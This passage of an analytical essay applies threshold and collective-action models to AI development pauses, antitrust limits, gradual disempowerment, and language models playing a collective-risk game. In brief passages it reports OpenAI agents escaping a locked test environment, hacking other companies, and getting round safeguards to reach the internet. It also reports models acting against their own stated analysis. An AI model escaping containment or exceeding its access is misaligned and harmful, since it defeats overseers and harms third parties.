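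Sanctions can create a critical mass where none exists. Suppose every actor who restrains also refuses to do business with takers, and each refusal lowers a taker's payoff by 0.002. A taker facing 498 such actors loses 0.996, slightly more than the 0.995 gained by taking. Beyond that point, restraint spreads because adopting it benefits the actor, as with a new name. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol can have this effect. They work only if the actors who restrain are willing to turn away business, which may be costly.

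A provision threshold causes a different problem. If a fishery needs 600 boats to hold back, an owner may join once 500 others have, since success then looks possible, but may go back to fishing once 600 others have joined, since that boat's restraint is no longer needed. Granovetter recognised this pattern in diners who avoid a restaurant when it is empty and again when it is too crowded. His simple model doesn't cover people who change their minds twice, and he noted that groups of such people may never reach a stable state.

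### When people differ

Even when everyone wants to conform, persuading some people to change may not lead others to follow. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr examined campaigns to end female genital cutting, many of which rely on some families stopping and others following. Families have a reason to conform, because cutting affects whether their daughters can marry. If all families needed to see the same share of others stop before stopping themselves, persuading slightly more than that share would end the practice. But families also disagree about whether cutting is good in itself, and Efferson and colleagues showed that, depending on how these views are distributed, there may be no tipping point. When most families are strongly attached to the practice, a campaign changes few families beyond those it persuades directly, almost regardless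 of its size or whom it targets.

They also warn against relying on experiments such as Centola's, in which people have no reason to prefer one option over another. If families cared only about matching each other, ending a harmful tradition would be fairly easy.

Campaigns often start with the people who are easiest to persuade, which tends to waste the campaign's influence. Suppose an organiser can persuade one member of Granovetter's altered crowd, where the riot stops at one person, to join whatever the others do. Persuading the person with a threshold of 0 changes nothing, because that person would join anyway. Persuading the person with a threshold of 99 brings the number of rioters to two, which is enough for the two people with a threshold of 2 to join, and eventually all 100 do. Efferson and colleagues proved that, if everyone a campaign targets responds, targeting people at random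 produces at least as much further change as targeting the most willing, and targeting the most resistant produces at least as much as targeting at random. In practice, the most resistant people are also the least likely to respond, as a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found, so Efferson and colleagues recommend targeting a representative sample.

For the same reason, the principal most willing to hold back may be a poor choice to lead others. Fishing-boat owners may learn little when a well-known conservationist stays in port, and much more when their toughest competitor does.

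### Adding followers to the calculation

To include influence in the decision rule, an adviser needs two forecasts. The first is how many others will hold back if the principal doesn't. The second is F, the number who will hold back only because the principal does, minus the number who will take more because the principal has left more for them. The principal's choice then changes the total by 1 + F instead of 1.

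The table compares the additive commons with a fishery that has the same costs and benefits but needs 600 of its 1,000 boats to hold back. The forecast for the fishery is that 599 others will hold back without the principal's example, with a standard error of 30.

| Followers (F) | Additive commons: principal's own gain | Additive commons: gain to all 1,000 | Fishery: chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
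| 0 | −0.995 | 4 | 1.3% |
| 15 | −0.92 | 64 | 20% |
| 50 | −0.745 | 204 | 46% |
| 199 | 0 | 800 | 51% |

Fifteen followers hardly matter to a self-interested principal in the additive commons. In the fishery, they raise the chance of being decisive from about 1 in 75 to just over the one in five that justifies holding back. Adding more followers eventually stops raising that chance, because about half the time the others would have reached the threshold of 600 without them. These figures depend on a forecast centred on the threshold. If the adviser expected only 400 others to hold back, even 50 followers would make practically no difference.

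The same arithmetic shows how strong imitation has to be in the additive commons. If each actor who restrains leads m others to do so on average, and each of those leads m more, one actor's restraint produces 1/(1 − m) restraining actors in total. If m is 0.5, the total is two. It reaches the required 200 only when m is 0.995, so each actor who restrains must lead almost one other to do so on average.

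### Why influence is easy to overstate

It is hard to tell influence from a shared cause. In an example Granovetter took from the sociologist Max Weber, people on a street open their umbrellas one after another when it starts to rain, but they are reacting to the rain and not to each other. If fuel prices rise and one owner stays in port, others may soon stay in too because of the price. An adviser who counted them all as followers would credit the first owner with the effect of the fuel price, and would also count boats that belong in the other forecast.

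Language models raise a similar problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when all members of a group are copies of one model, agents that respond to their circumstances can behave exactly like agents that follow a fixed rule. So if one agent shows restraint and fifty others then do the same, the fifty may not have noticed the first.

People also remember the first movers whom others followed and forget the rest. In Granovetter's random crowds, the same person breaking the same window leads to a riot in one crowd and to nothing in another. Andreoni and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that people expect too much of their own example. When they fitted their model to the players' choices, the average player behaved as if switching would bring the change forward by about 1.7 rounds. In the baseline societies, the change never came. (Some players may simply have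 enjoyed not conforming, since those who switched early tended to be nonconformists.)

Several actors can also claim the same followers. In Granovetter's first crowd, each person can truthfully say that everyone with a higher threshold joined because of them. These claims add up to 4,950 followers in a crowd of 100. Each claim is correct for the person deciding whether to join, as long as the others' choices stay as they are. But an adviser who tells each of 50 principals in one fishery to expect the same 15 followers has promised 750 followers when only 15 exist.

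Estimates of influence can come from better evidence than a hunch. In 1977, David Dozier tested a threshold model on the spread of family planning through 23 Korean villages. He used data on the women in 18 villages to predict the outcome in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their personal thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter thought even the good results called for caution, because Dozier could have measured some of the characteristics only after women had begun to adopt family planning.

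Few advisers will have data like that, but an adviser in a fishery can ask which owners have said they would hold back if the principal did, whether those owners would see the principal do it, and what they did the last time someone tried. If the principal can name 15 owners who have made that promise and kept similar ones before, the adviser can include them in the calculation. If the principal can only say that somebody has to set an example, an honest estimate of F is close to zero.

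## Whether a small number of AI developers makes each one decisive

Restraint in AI involves two commons problems with very different numbers of actors. In the first, millions of people and firms decide how much of their work to hand to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these systems will gradually take control of economies and states away from people. In the second, a handful of companies decide how quickly to build more capable systems.

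No single actor's restraint decides the outcome in the larger commons. A firm that holds back gets almost none of the benefit, and a competitor may take the business it turns down. A self-interested firm should therefore accept that business, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsman adds another animal.

It is harder to judge whether one actor's restraint would be decisive when the group is small. The leading AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are so few that one of them could plausibly change the outcome alone. But if one holds back, the others may take its place.

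### What small numbers change

Olson made an exception for quite small groups, and an example shows why. Suppose an actor gives up 1 unit of value by restraining itself, which creates 5 units shared equally among all the actors, including itself. If there are three actors, it gets back 1.67 units, so it should restrain itself whatever the others do. If there are more than five, it gets back less than it gave up.

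This exception depends on the actors receiving a large share of the benefit. The leading AI developers have much of the control, but most of the people who would benefit from safer development work elsewhere. If three developers together receive a tenth of the benefit, each gets back only 0.17 for every 1 it gives up. A developer that cares only about its own income is then in nearly as bad a position as the herdsman. One that weighs everyone's gains equally with its own should still hold back, as long as doing so has an effect.

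Small numbers do make it easier for developers to rely on one another. Suppose a joint pause works only if every developer takes part, and each loses 1 by pausing and gains 5 if all of them pause. In a group of three, a self-interested developer should pause if each of the other two is at least 45% likely to do so. In a group of a thousand, that threshold rises to 99.84%. A few large companies can also watch one another closely, and journalists notice when one of them changes course.

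Whether a large market share makes a developer decisive depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from everyday use, a company with 30% of the market can prevent up to 30% of the harm by improving its own safeguards, provided its customers don't leave for a less careful rival. But if the danger begins when any company first builds a certain capability, decisiveness depends on which company gets there first and how far behind the next one is, not on market share.

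### A model of arrival dates

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are on course to build a dangerous capability in months 0, 2 and 3, and an outside rival will build it in month 9. Everyone benefits from each extra month before the first of the four builds it, because people can use the time to prepare.

| Who pauses, and for how long | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | First arrival | Delay |
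|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 3 | Month 0 | None |
| A, six months | 6 | 2 | 3 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| B, six months | 0 | 8 | 3 | Month 0 | None |
| A and B, six months | 6 | 8 | 3 | Month 3 | 3 months |
| All three, six months | 6 | 8 | 9 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| All three, nine months | 9 | 11 | 12 | Month 9 | 9 months |

If A pauses alone, the world gains only the two months until B arrives. Extending A's pause beyond two months adds nothing. If B pauses alone, the world gains no time, because A is ahead. If all three pause together, the world gains at most nine months, because the outside rival arrives then whatever they do.

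The first arrival is the earliest of the four dates. This is Hirshleifer's case in which the smallest effort sets the level for everyone.

The value of B's pause therefore depends entirely on whether A and C also pause. When all three pause for six months, the first arrival comes in month 6. If only B dropped out, it would come in month 2, and the world would lose four months. The world would lose six months if only A dropped out, and three if only C did. An adviser to B can accurately say both that pausing alone would change nothing and that B is decisive once A and C have paused.

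The three would still have to agree on the terms. If each pauses for six months, A keeps its two-month lead over B. If they agree instead that nobody may build the capability before month 6, A has to wait six months, B four and C three, and A loses its lead. The capability first arrives in month 6 either way, but A would prefer equal pauses and its rivals would prefer a common date.

Real developers don't know these dates, and may not know who is ahead. Suppose there is a one in four chance that A and B are in the opposite order, with B arriving in month 0 and A in month 2. On average, a six-month pause by B alone would then gain half a month, and one by A alone would gain a month and a half. B's restraint can therefore be worth something even if most people think A is ahead.

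### What the model leaves out

In the model, developers don't react to each other, but real developers might. Suppose A pauses for six months, and B and C either both do the same, with probability p, or both carry on. The expected delay is then 2 + 4p months, so a one in four chance that they copy A raises it from two months to three. Rivals could also speed up. If B sees a chance to take the lead and works hard enough to arrive in month 1, A's pause delays the outcome by only one month.

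A pause can also persuade outsiders. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its next model needs more safety work is more convincing than one that only issues warnings. Legislators might respond by imposing the same delay on B and C, which would delay the first arrival as much as if they had copied A.

The value of a month's delay also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, so the same delay would now achieve more.

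The model also treats all developers as equally careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that Anthropic is right not to stop alone if, for example, things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does. If a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping alone would be the better choice only when it had more than a 57% chance of causing one.

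That result depends on the 20-percentage-point gap between Anthropic and its rivals. If the chance with somebody else in front were 75%, stopping alone would need only a 25% chance of leading to a slowdown. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that each developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. An adviser to one of them should therefore ask for evidence of the gap from outside the company.

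A careful developer can also speed up the race by taking part in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but also that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to set a good example causes others to race too, and that it could set the example from second place. If B will arrive in month 2 rather than month 5 because of competition with A, then A has caused the loss of three months that it might later claim credit for trying to recover.

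### Whether it pays to break a joint pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the developers as being in a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Whether that label fits depends on how much a developer would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

Suppose again that each developer loses 1 from a joint pause and gains 5, for a net gain of 4. A developer that secretly continues destroys the benefit, but it avoids that loss and takes the lead. If the lead is worth less than 4, the developer does better to keep its word. The problem is then whether the developers are confident that the others will pause too, as it was for Hume's two neighbours with their meadow. If the lead is worth more than 4, continuing is better whatever the others do, and the developers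 are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspection can turn the dilemma into a problem of confidence, where each developer will keep to a pause if it trusts the others to do the same. Suppose a head start is worth 1 for every month before the others notice and resume. A developer might then gain by breaking the pause if the others need six months to notice, but not if they notice within three. Inspectors can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as they would find it before the head start became valuable enough to justify it.

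In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein doubts that anyone can do this soon. He quotes Anthropic's warnings that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that governments took decades to build the verification systems for earlier arms treaties. He thinks a pause would be unenforceable without monitoring the chip supply chain, where TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacturing. If he is right, the companies and governments that control the chip supply may be more decisive than any single AI developer.

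Inspectors also need to know what they are inspecting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what "pacing" AI development would mean or how to carry it out. Checking it is harder than counting boats in a harbour, because a developer can stop training one model, continue to improve another and honestly believe that it has kept its promise.

### From conditional promises to a slowdown plan

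In February 2026 Anthropic loosened an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in the report that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that was missing.

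Goldstein quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful slowdown. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Like an agreement that takes effect only when enough parties sign, this offer required no sacrifice from Anthropic while the others stayed out.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Signing committed no company to anything. An earlier open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people in 2023, asked all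 developers to pause for six months, and Felstead notes that none did.

An accident forced OpenAI to stop some work that summer. Axios reported that the company's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had made it pause its model training.

Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on the weekend of 12 September. He proposed three steps:

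1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

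Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two depended on rivals and governments.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded in favour. Within days, they and other industry leaders had said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

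This is evidence that one developer's example can spread, but giving evaluators offices, badges and laptops is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing months of progress. Altman's promise is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would copy a delay. The general statements in favour of slowing down are even weaker evidence, because nobody had to slow down to make them.

President Trump opposed a slowdown. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating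 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better audits may make each developer more careful, but they don't by themselves change when any developer reaches superintelligence.

### Why the developers can't simply agree

The groups that van de Kragt and colleagues studied succeeded by talking and then naming who would contribute. Similar talks between AI companies could be illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 21 September 2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

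Felstead explained in June how a joint pause could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

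Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead allows that judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers could test this only by recommending a course that would lead to years of litigation and possibly triple damages.

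The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
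|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend than a joint agreement, but still looks like a coordinated restraint |
| All sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

This is nearly the opposite of what the arrival model recommends. A company that pauses alone is fairly safe legally but achieves the least. Notification, verification and penalties would make a joint pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

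Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also remove the worry that a rival will continue, at least within the country that passes it, but Felstead considered it the least likely solution in the near term. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of what OpenAI does by itself, but it doesn't make a binding agreement with Anthropic legal.

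### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model.

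Unlike the slowdown Anthropic offered in June, this delay didn't depend on what rivals did. Amodei said that neither an accident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

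It is harder to say how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have disagreed, or to have seen some benefit in the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay had badly hurt the company's prospects.

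Some readers doubted that Anthropic had slowed down at all. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, a problem that embedded evaluators should solve. The transfer of 100 employees is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

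Even a real pause in pretraining doesn't stop the rest of a company's research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period could matter more if developers kept using it as progress accelerated. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

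In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

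### Whether a rival has followed

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), they also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Endorsing these policies does not itself delay a model.

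OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That delay came before Anthropic's, so it can't have been a response to it. OpenAI lost time, and Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would hold off on selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety efforts. Both decisions required more sacrifice from OpenAI than an endorsement would, but neither shows that it will wait because a rival has waited.

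Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked on 1 December whether anyone else would slow down. News reports over the next two days named no rival that had matched the delay. A few days is too short to conclude that none will, but when Anthropic made the decision, an adviser to the company would have had no grounds for counting on others to follow. For now, the best estimate of F, the number who hold back only because the principal does, is zero.

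### Who benefits from a slower race

A proposal to slow everyone down can benefit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the company instead of the public.

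The arrival model suggests testing this objection by asking whether the leader would accept a common date. Equal pauses preserve A's lead, whereas a common date removes it, so a leader that supports only equal pauses gives up less than it appears to. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would also protect the leader from newcomers. But a delay gives the world the same number of months whatever the proposer's motives. Karpf's argument is therefore a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules and check compliance, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown.

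The short US lead over China is a more serious limit. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the model, the three developers can together gain at most six months if the outside rival arrives in month 6, and at most twelve if it arrives in month 12. Goldstein believes that a global pause is impossible without Beijing, and that China has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce the American advantage.

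Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from this. Amodei thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants to slow down while keeping export controls on China, which would delay the outside rival and give the other developers more time. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

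They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. No model of arrival dates can settle that, but this one shows what each answer requires. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. If the rival is 6 to 12 months behind, American developers can't gain that much by themselves unless export controls slow the rival considerably.

### Which structure fits best

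A single AI developer near the frontier can undo the restraint of all the others by continuing, so a threshold of k out of N describes frontier development poorly. In a fishery that needs 600 of its 1,000 boats to hold back, by contrast, the other 400 can keep fishing without ruining what the 600 have achieved. Delaying AI development requires every developer near the frontier to hold back, but which developers count as near depends on how long the delay has to be.

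| Delay in the first arrival | Who has to hold back in the model |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | A |
| More than 2 and up to 3 months | A and B |
| More than 3 and up to 9 months | A, B and C |
| More than 9 months | All three and the outside rival |

The leader is therefore decisive for a short delay on its own. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and if Anthropic leads by more than that, no rival will fill the gap and the delay will have its full, though very small, effect. Companies further back are decisive only for longer delays, and only if those ahead of them also wait. An adviser to one of these companies could honestly recommend a joint pause with inspection while advising against pausing alone.

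Tipping is a better description of how safety practices spread. Amodei says Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in, but a rival that believes them still has a reason to adopt it. Copying a popular practice makes a company more attractive to the people it wants to hire, whereas copying a delay puts it further behind any rival that doesn't delay. The second company to copy a delay therefore loses as much ground as the first, until nearly every company that could take the lead has stopped.

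## AI systems as advisers in threshold games

An AI developer can hire experts to work out whether its own restraint would matter. Most people can't, but AI systems could give them similar advice cheaply. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work and judgement, and the main dispute over it became whether such advice would be enough to keep people in control.

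### Whether good advice would keep people in power

In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control this way if each had an AI system that reliably served their intentions at little extra cost. He expected people to ask such systems where a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead, and to do something else if the answer was that people would end up with no power. He added that problems requiring coordination might be different.

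Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that powerful people are less free than this assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers get money and status from the institutions they lead, and in return largely do what those institutions need to grow or survive. David Krueger, a co-author, stressed competition. He argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will lose to one that lets AI decide.

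Krueger gave the example of two teams, each made up of people and AI systems. Only the more powerful team survives the week. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, provided that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicted that the first team would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt answered that keeping people in charge should put a team at almost no disadvantage if AI is aligned, because the AI can compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gains. If the teams started level, the careful one would have almost a 50% chance of winning. He found worse odds if the careful team had to spend a month on alignment work that succeeds half the time. If that team was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it had a one-in-six chance of winning with its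 people in charge. But he regarded that as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment.

Greenblatt thought they disagreed about whether safety sets a firm back once or every year. A careful firm that loses 5% once stays at 95% of its rivals' size. If it instead falls another 2% behind every year, it is 36% of their size after 50 years and 13% after a century.

Greenblatt and his critics also disagreed about whether a person's own choice determines if they keep their power. Greenblatt expected shareholders, board members and politicians to protect their own positions without coordinating with anyone. He supposed that his critics thought one person's efforts would make a negligible difference.

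His argument is strongest where power is private property. A shareholder whose adviser warns that a plan will ruin the company can sell, whatever the other shareholders do. Most people, though, have power only as part of a group. Workers can bargain because their employer needs enough of them, and a single voter is almost never decisive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens this kind of power as it replaces human labour. An accurate adviser might have to tell a worker that workers are losing their bargaining power and that one person's refusal to use AI won't prevent it.

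Greenblatt accepted that ordinary people shouldn't find his view reassuring, since a few people might keep most of the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise argues that the most convincing versions of the threat either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. One of the original paper's co-authors conceded that aligned AI might be enough, and thought the main question was how hard it would be for people to coordinate.

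Advice also helps only those who ask for it and listen. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but either didn't ask or didn't follow their advice. Byrnes also doubted that the American officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic would have asked an AI whether to make testing illegal. He expected they would have asked what the standard procedure was.

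Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposed that everyone had a loyal AI representative. Companies and states would have them too, and could pay for much more powerful ones. Even if all representatives were equally powerful, a company's representatives could share information and follow one plan, while individuals' representatives would serve millions of different aims. He thought people would be better off with representatives than without, but would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

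Greenblatt's case for advice is good when one person can solve the problem alone. But when a problem has a high threshold, even perfect advice to each person separately can leave everyone with a reason not to act. His brief exception for coordination therefore covers much of what his critics were worried about.

### What models say and what they do

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports 3,950 plays of the collective-risk game by five language models, under the rules of Milinski and colleagues' original experiment. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the final total is below 120, the players may lose everything they have kept.

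An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk of loss is below 50% and exactly the target amount when it is above 50%. Human groups reached the target more often when the risk was high.

The table shows each model's average payment when copies of it filled all six places. The last column comes from separate questions, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, about whether a player would earn more by paying an equal share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it.

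| Model | Paid at no risk | Paid at 10% risk | Paid at 90% risk | Correct answers about which option earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 46% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | |

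Every model except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. A very cautious player might pay to remove a 10% risk of losing everything, but neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain paying when nothing is at risk.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified the option that earned more. At a 10% risk, they picked paying nothing in 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds, yet in those same games they paid an average of 20.1, almost the same as the 20.3 they paid at a 90% risk. Qwen answered all 90 times that paying nothing earned more, which is false at a 90% risk, but it kept paying.

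The original instructions did not tell the models what to aim for. When the researchers used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, the average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini, but both still paid about 20 at a 10% risk. With these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

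A model's stated analysis is therefore poor evidence of how it will act, and vice versa. An AI system could recommend the correct decision and then make a different one when allowed to handle the payments. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the question set out the two options side by side and the request for a payment did not. The researchers also chose the kind of models that companies might deploy in large numbers, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

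### The last payment

The final round directly tests whether a model recognises that it is decisive. If the pool holds 108 and the other five players each pay 2, it reaches 118 and needs the sixth player's 2 units to reach the target of 120. If it holds between 110 and 118, the others can reach the target without that player. The table shows how often each model paid nothing in these situations, in all games that used the original instructions.

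| Model | Pool already at 120 | Others can reach 120 by paying 2 each | Player's own 2 units also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% | 4% | 0% |

A player who has already paid 18 has 22 left. If the others will each pay 2, paying the last 2 leaves the player with 20 for certain. Keeping that 2 leaves an average of 19.8 if the risk of losing everything is 10%, and less if the risk is higher. An honest adviser should recommend the last payment even when the risk was too low to justify starting, because nobody can recover what they have already paid.

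Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. When it played with five partners programmed to contribute 2 units every round, its group missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by 2 units. Gemini's group reached the target in all 50 games with the same partners. Grok made the opposite mistake and kept contributing after its group had reached the target.

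GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to following the decision rule, but that didn't always help when all six players were copies of it. Its groups reached the target in 92% of games when the pool stood at exactly 108 before the last round, but in only 27% when it was higher. If the pool holds 110, one player can safely pay nothing, and each player can see that the other five could manage without it. If each independently pays nothing 53% of the time and 2 units otherwise, the group succeeds only about 8% of the time. Accurate advice to six people could fail the same way if each adviser assumed that the other five would pay.

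The experiment also bears on Krueger's worry about competition. Within a group, whoever contributes least always has the highest expected payoff, even if their low contribution makes everyone poorer. Simulated agents copied whichever model earned more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen, and at a 90% risk the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, and its groups reached the target. Competition can therefore favour agents that harm their own group, but it doesn't always.

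### More reasoning and different wording

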